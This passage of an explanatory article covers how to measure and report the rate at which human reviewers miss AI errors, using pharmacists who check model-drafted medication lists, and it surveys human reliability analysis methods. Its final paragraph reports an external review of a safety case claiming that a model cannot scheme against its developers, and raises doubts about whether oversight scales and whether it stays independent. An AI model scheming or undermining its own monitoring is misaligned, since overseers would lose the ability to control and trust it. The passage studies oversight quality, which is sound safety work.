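| Wrong list (200) | 72 | 128 |

About four in five rejected lists would then be correct. Pharmacists who see this may start to approve lists more readily, which would raise the miss rate.

Stein also recommends tracking how often reviewers accept AI recommendations. This is easy to do, but it reveals little about the miss rate when the model is good. If the pharmacists never rejected a correct list, they would approve between 98% of all lists (if they caught every error) and 100% (if they caught none). The miss rate can therefore change the approval rate by at most two percentage points, and a small change in how often they reject correct lists could hide that.

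#### Errors that are easier than the real ones

People who invent errors tend to invent ones they can recognize. Suppose 15 of the 30 seeded errors were wrong doses and 15 were missing medicines, and the pharmacists missed 3 of the wrong doses and 9 of the missing medicines. The miss rates are then 20% and 60%, and the overall rate of 40% applies only if the model makes the two kinds of error equally often.

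| Share of the model's errors that are missing medicines | Miss rate | Uncaught errors, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 60 |
| 50% | 40% | 80 |
| 75% | 50% | 100 |

To learn the real mix, the hospital could have a pharmacist write lists from the charts of 1,000 randomly chosen patients and compare them with the model's drafts. The comparison should find about 20 wrong drafts. These make the best seeds because they contain the model's own errors, and the hospital can send them to pharmacists who haven't seen them. The test would still be somewhat too easy, because an error that the auditing pharmacist also overlooks can't become a seed. Such errors are likely, since cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for pharmacists too.

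#### Reviewers who know about the test

People who suspect a test are likely to read more carefully, so the measured miss rate is probably too low. The hospital can tell its staff that it runs tests without saying when. Afterwards, it can ask them to guess which lists were seeds. If they guess much better than chance, the seeds differ noticeably from the other lists.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and reviewers look harder when they find more of them. If the hospital adds 30 seeds to 1,000 lists that contain 20 real errors, the share of lists with errors rises from 2% to almost 5%. Spreading the same 30 seeds over the whole year would raise it only to 2.3%.

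A company that never stops seeding can count its reviewers' extra care as a benefit. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) proposes a similar "wild idea" for nuclear control rooms, in which a system would give operators good and bad advice in random sequences to keep them active. Permanent seeding in a hospital would be less drastic, because the seeds would concern copied records. But a company that stops seeding after a month can't assume that its reviewers will stay as careful.

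#### Reviewers who judge first

If the pharmacists write their own list before seeing the draft, the hospital can also learn why they miss errors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct initial decision after wrong AI advice, and adds that researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first decision already agreed with the AI. A pharmacist whose own list already had the same mistake as the draft hasn't relied on the model.

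Both cases count toward the miss rate, but they call for different remedies. If most of the misses were changes from right to wrong, the hospital could require a reason for every change. If most of the pharmacists made the error on their own, training or a better chart would help more. The hospital should use this design only if its pharmacists normally judge first, because otherwise it would measure a review they don't do.

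### Report a range

The hospital can now report a miss rate of 0.36 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.52). At that rate, reviewers miss 72 of 200 errors (range 43 to 104), which gives a risk reduction factor of 2.8 (range 1.9 to 4.7).

The 200 is uncertain too. If the 2% came from an audit that found 20 errors in 1,000 lists, the true error rate could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Combining the two uncertainties gives roughly 40 to 130 uncaught errors a year. This range doesn't include the uncertainty about the mix of errors, so the safety case should show results for different mixes separately.

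The mean is the right choice for predicting how many patients will get a wrong list, but the upper end is a more cautious choice for checking a safety limit. If the hospital allows 100 uncaught errors out of 200, the mean is well below that limit, but there is still about a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.5.

The safety case should also say when the miss rate should no longer be relied on. The Energy Institute's last step is to review whether the assumptions still hold, and a new version of the model, a new screen layout or a heavier workload could each change the miss rate. Stein warns that the quality of oversight at deployment may not predict its quality after two years of use, and suggests treating falling detection rates in blind tests as an early warning. With 30 tests a year, only a large fall would be a reliable warning, because chance alone could easily produce a rise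 from 12 misses to 18.

### What recent HRA work proposes

Much of the recent HRA research is about using AI to carry out HRA rather than estimating a miss rate for people who check AI output. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys tools that detect errors and monitor operators for fatigue or stress. For *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write an analysis of a nuclear accident scenario, which two experts then reviewed. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) warns of "plausible but unreviewed quantification". A miss rate that a language model suggests is itself an AI output and needs the same evidence as any other.

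Researchers differ on whether existing methods can handle AI. Bye thinks analysts can still use methods that start from the human, because what matters is the person's role, not how engineers built the technology. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, agree that analysts could fit AI into existing categories, such as the quality of software or the operator's training. But nobody set the values in those categories with AI in mind, and the three researchers would prefer new task types. These positions are compatible, because a method can describe the pharmacist's task well and still have no sound number for it.

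Bye questions whether someone can still intervene after a long period of only monitoring. Skogstad and colleagues expect analysts to be too optimistic about people who rarely act.

The most detailed proposals come from a website on AI in nuclear operations. Its page *Human Reliability Analysis* lists new kinds of failure for analysts to model: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting invented information as fact. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends combining three methods. The analyst first uses ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios in which a wrong action seems right, then IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, to identify how a person's thinking could fail in each scenario, and finally SPAR-H to estimate the probability of failure.

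SPAR-H is the weakest part of that sequence. Its dependence formulas connect one failure to the next, but *Report 5* says they can't handle an earlier action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response together. *Performance Shaping Factors* proposes new factors, such as how well the operator's trust matches the AI's reliability and how specific its advice is. Wrong advice is supposed to be more dangerous when it is specific than when it is vague. That is plausible, but none of the factors has a measured value. As of April 2026, according to the website, all such values were illustrative, and there were no data on how often people in nuclear work make errors when a language model advises them.

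Until such data exist, *PSA Integration* recommends pessimistic values for both the AI's reliability and automation bias. If the AI system still brings a net benefit under those values, the exact numbers matter less. The hospital might pessimistically assume that the model gets 4% of lists wrong and that pharmacists miss 65% of its errors, which would leave 260 wrong lists in 10,000. If pharmacists who write the lists themselves get more than 2.6% wrong, the hospital is better off with the model even on these assumptions.

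Stein's paper gives no error probabilities for reviewers either. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, calculate them for pilots' actions in the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. In their model, stress and poor attention raise the chance of one error with the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. These figures describe handling an aircraft's controls, though someone could easily borrow one for AI review because the paper mentions AI in its first sentence. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failures of AI systems to future work.

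### Common mistakes and how to spot them

A regulator or manager who reads someone else's safety case can look for these signs.

| Mistake | Sign in the safety case | Effect on the 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong HEART type | A miss rate of 0.003 or lower, from a task description that mentions "some checking" or an automated supervisor | 0.6 uncaught, when the hospital's own test suggests 72 |
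| Independence assumed | The case multiplies failure probabilities without explaining what the reviewer sees first | 20 uncaught at 0.1, instead of 46 with moderate dependence |
| Second reviewer credited in full | The miss rate for two people is the square of the rate for one | 2 uncaught at 0.1, instead of 10 with THERP's value for a second checker |
| Average accuracy used as the miss rate | The denominator is all outputs, including the correct ones | 23 uncaught at the flight simulator's overall error rate, instead of 106 |

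Radpour (2026) also assumes independence in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a researcher misses 20% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, Radpour calculates that both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. But if the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, both miss 20%, and the AI adds nothing. If the researcher stops looking and relies on the AI, 30% of hazards are missed, which is worse than having no AI. Radpour concedes that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong output, but argues that they stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. However, the aid in the flight simulator only advised, and students who had it still missed far more of the events it didn't announce than students without it.

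A second reviewer may not provide a second check. At one plant in the Energy Institute's guidance, a procedure required two operators to verify each chemical before adding it to a batch. The operators thought this meant they should work as a team, so one checked the chemical while the other filled in the form, and both signed. If the safety case cites two signatures as evidence of two checks, the regulator should ask what each person looked at.

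In the flight simulator, students with the aid made errors on about 11% of all events, but on 53% of the 12 events where the aid failed. The AI model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

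Some safety cases rely on human oversight without giving a miss rate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that a model is unable to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The company assumes that its internal AI systems will be overseen at least as well as its human employees are. The outside reviewers object that the company describes this oversight only abstractly and that the human baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". They also doubt that the capacity for review will grow with the volume of AI output. They add that oversight is no longer independent if AI systems help write the software that monitors AI systems. The hospital would have the same problem if its model also wrote the chart summaries that the pharmacists check the lists against.
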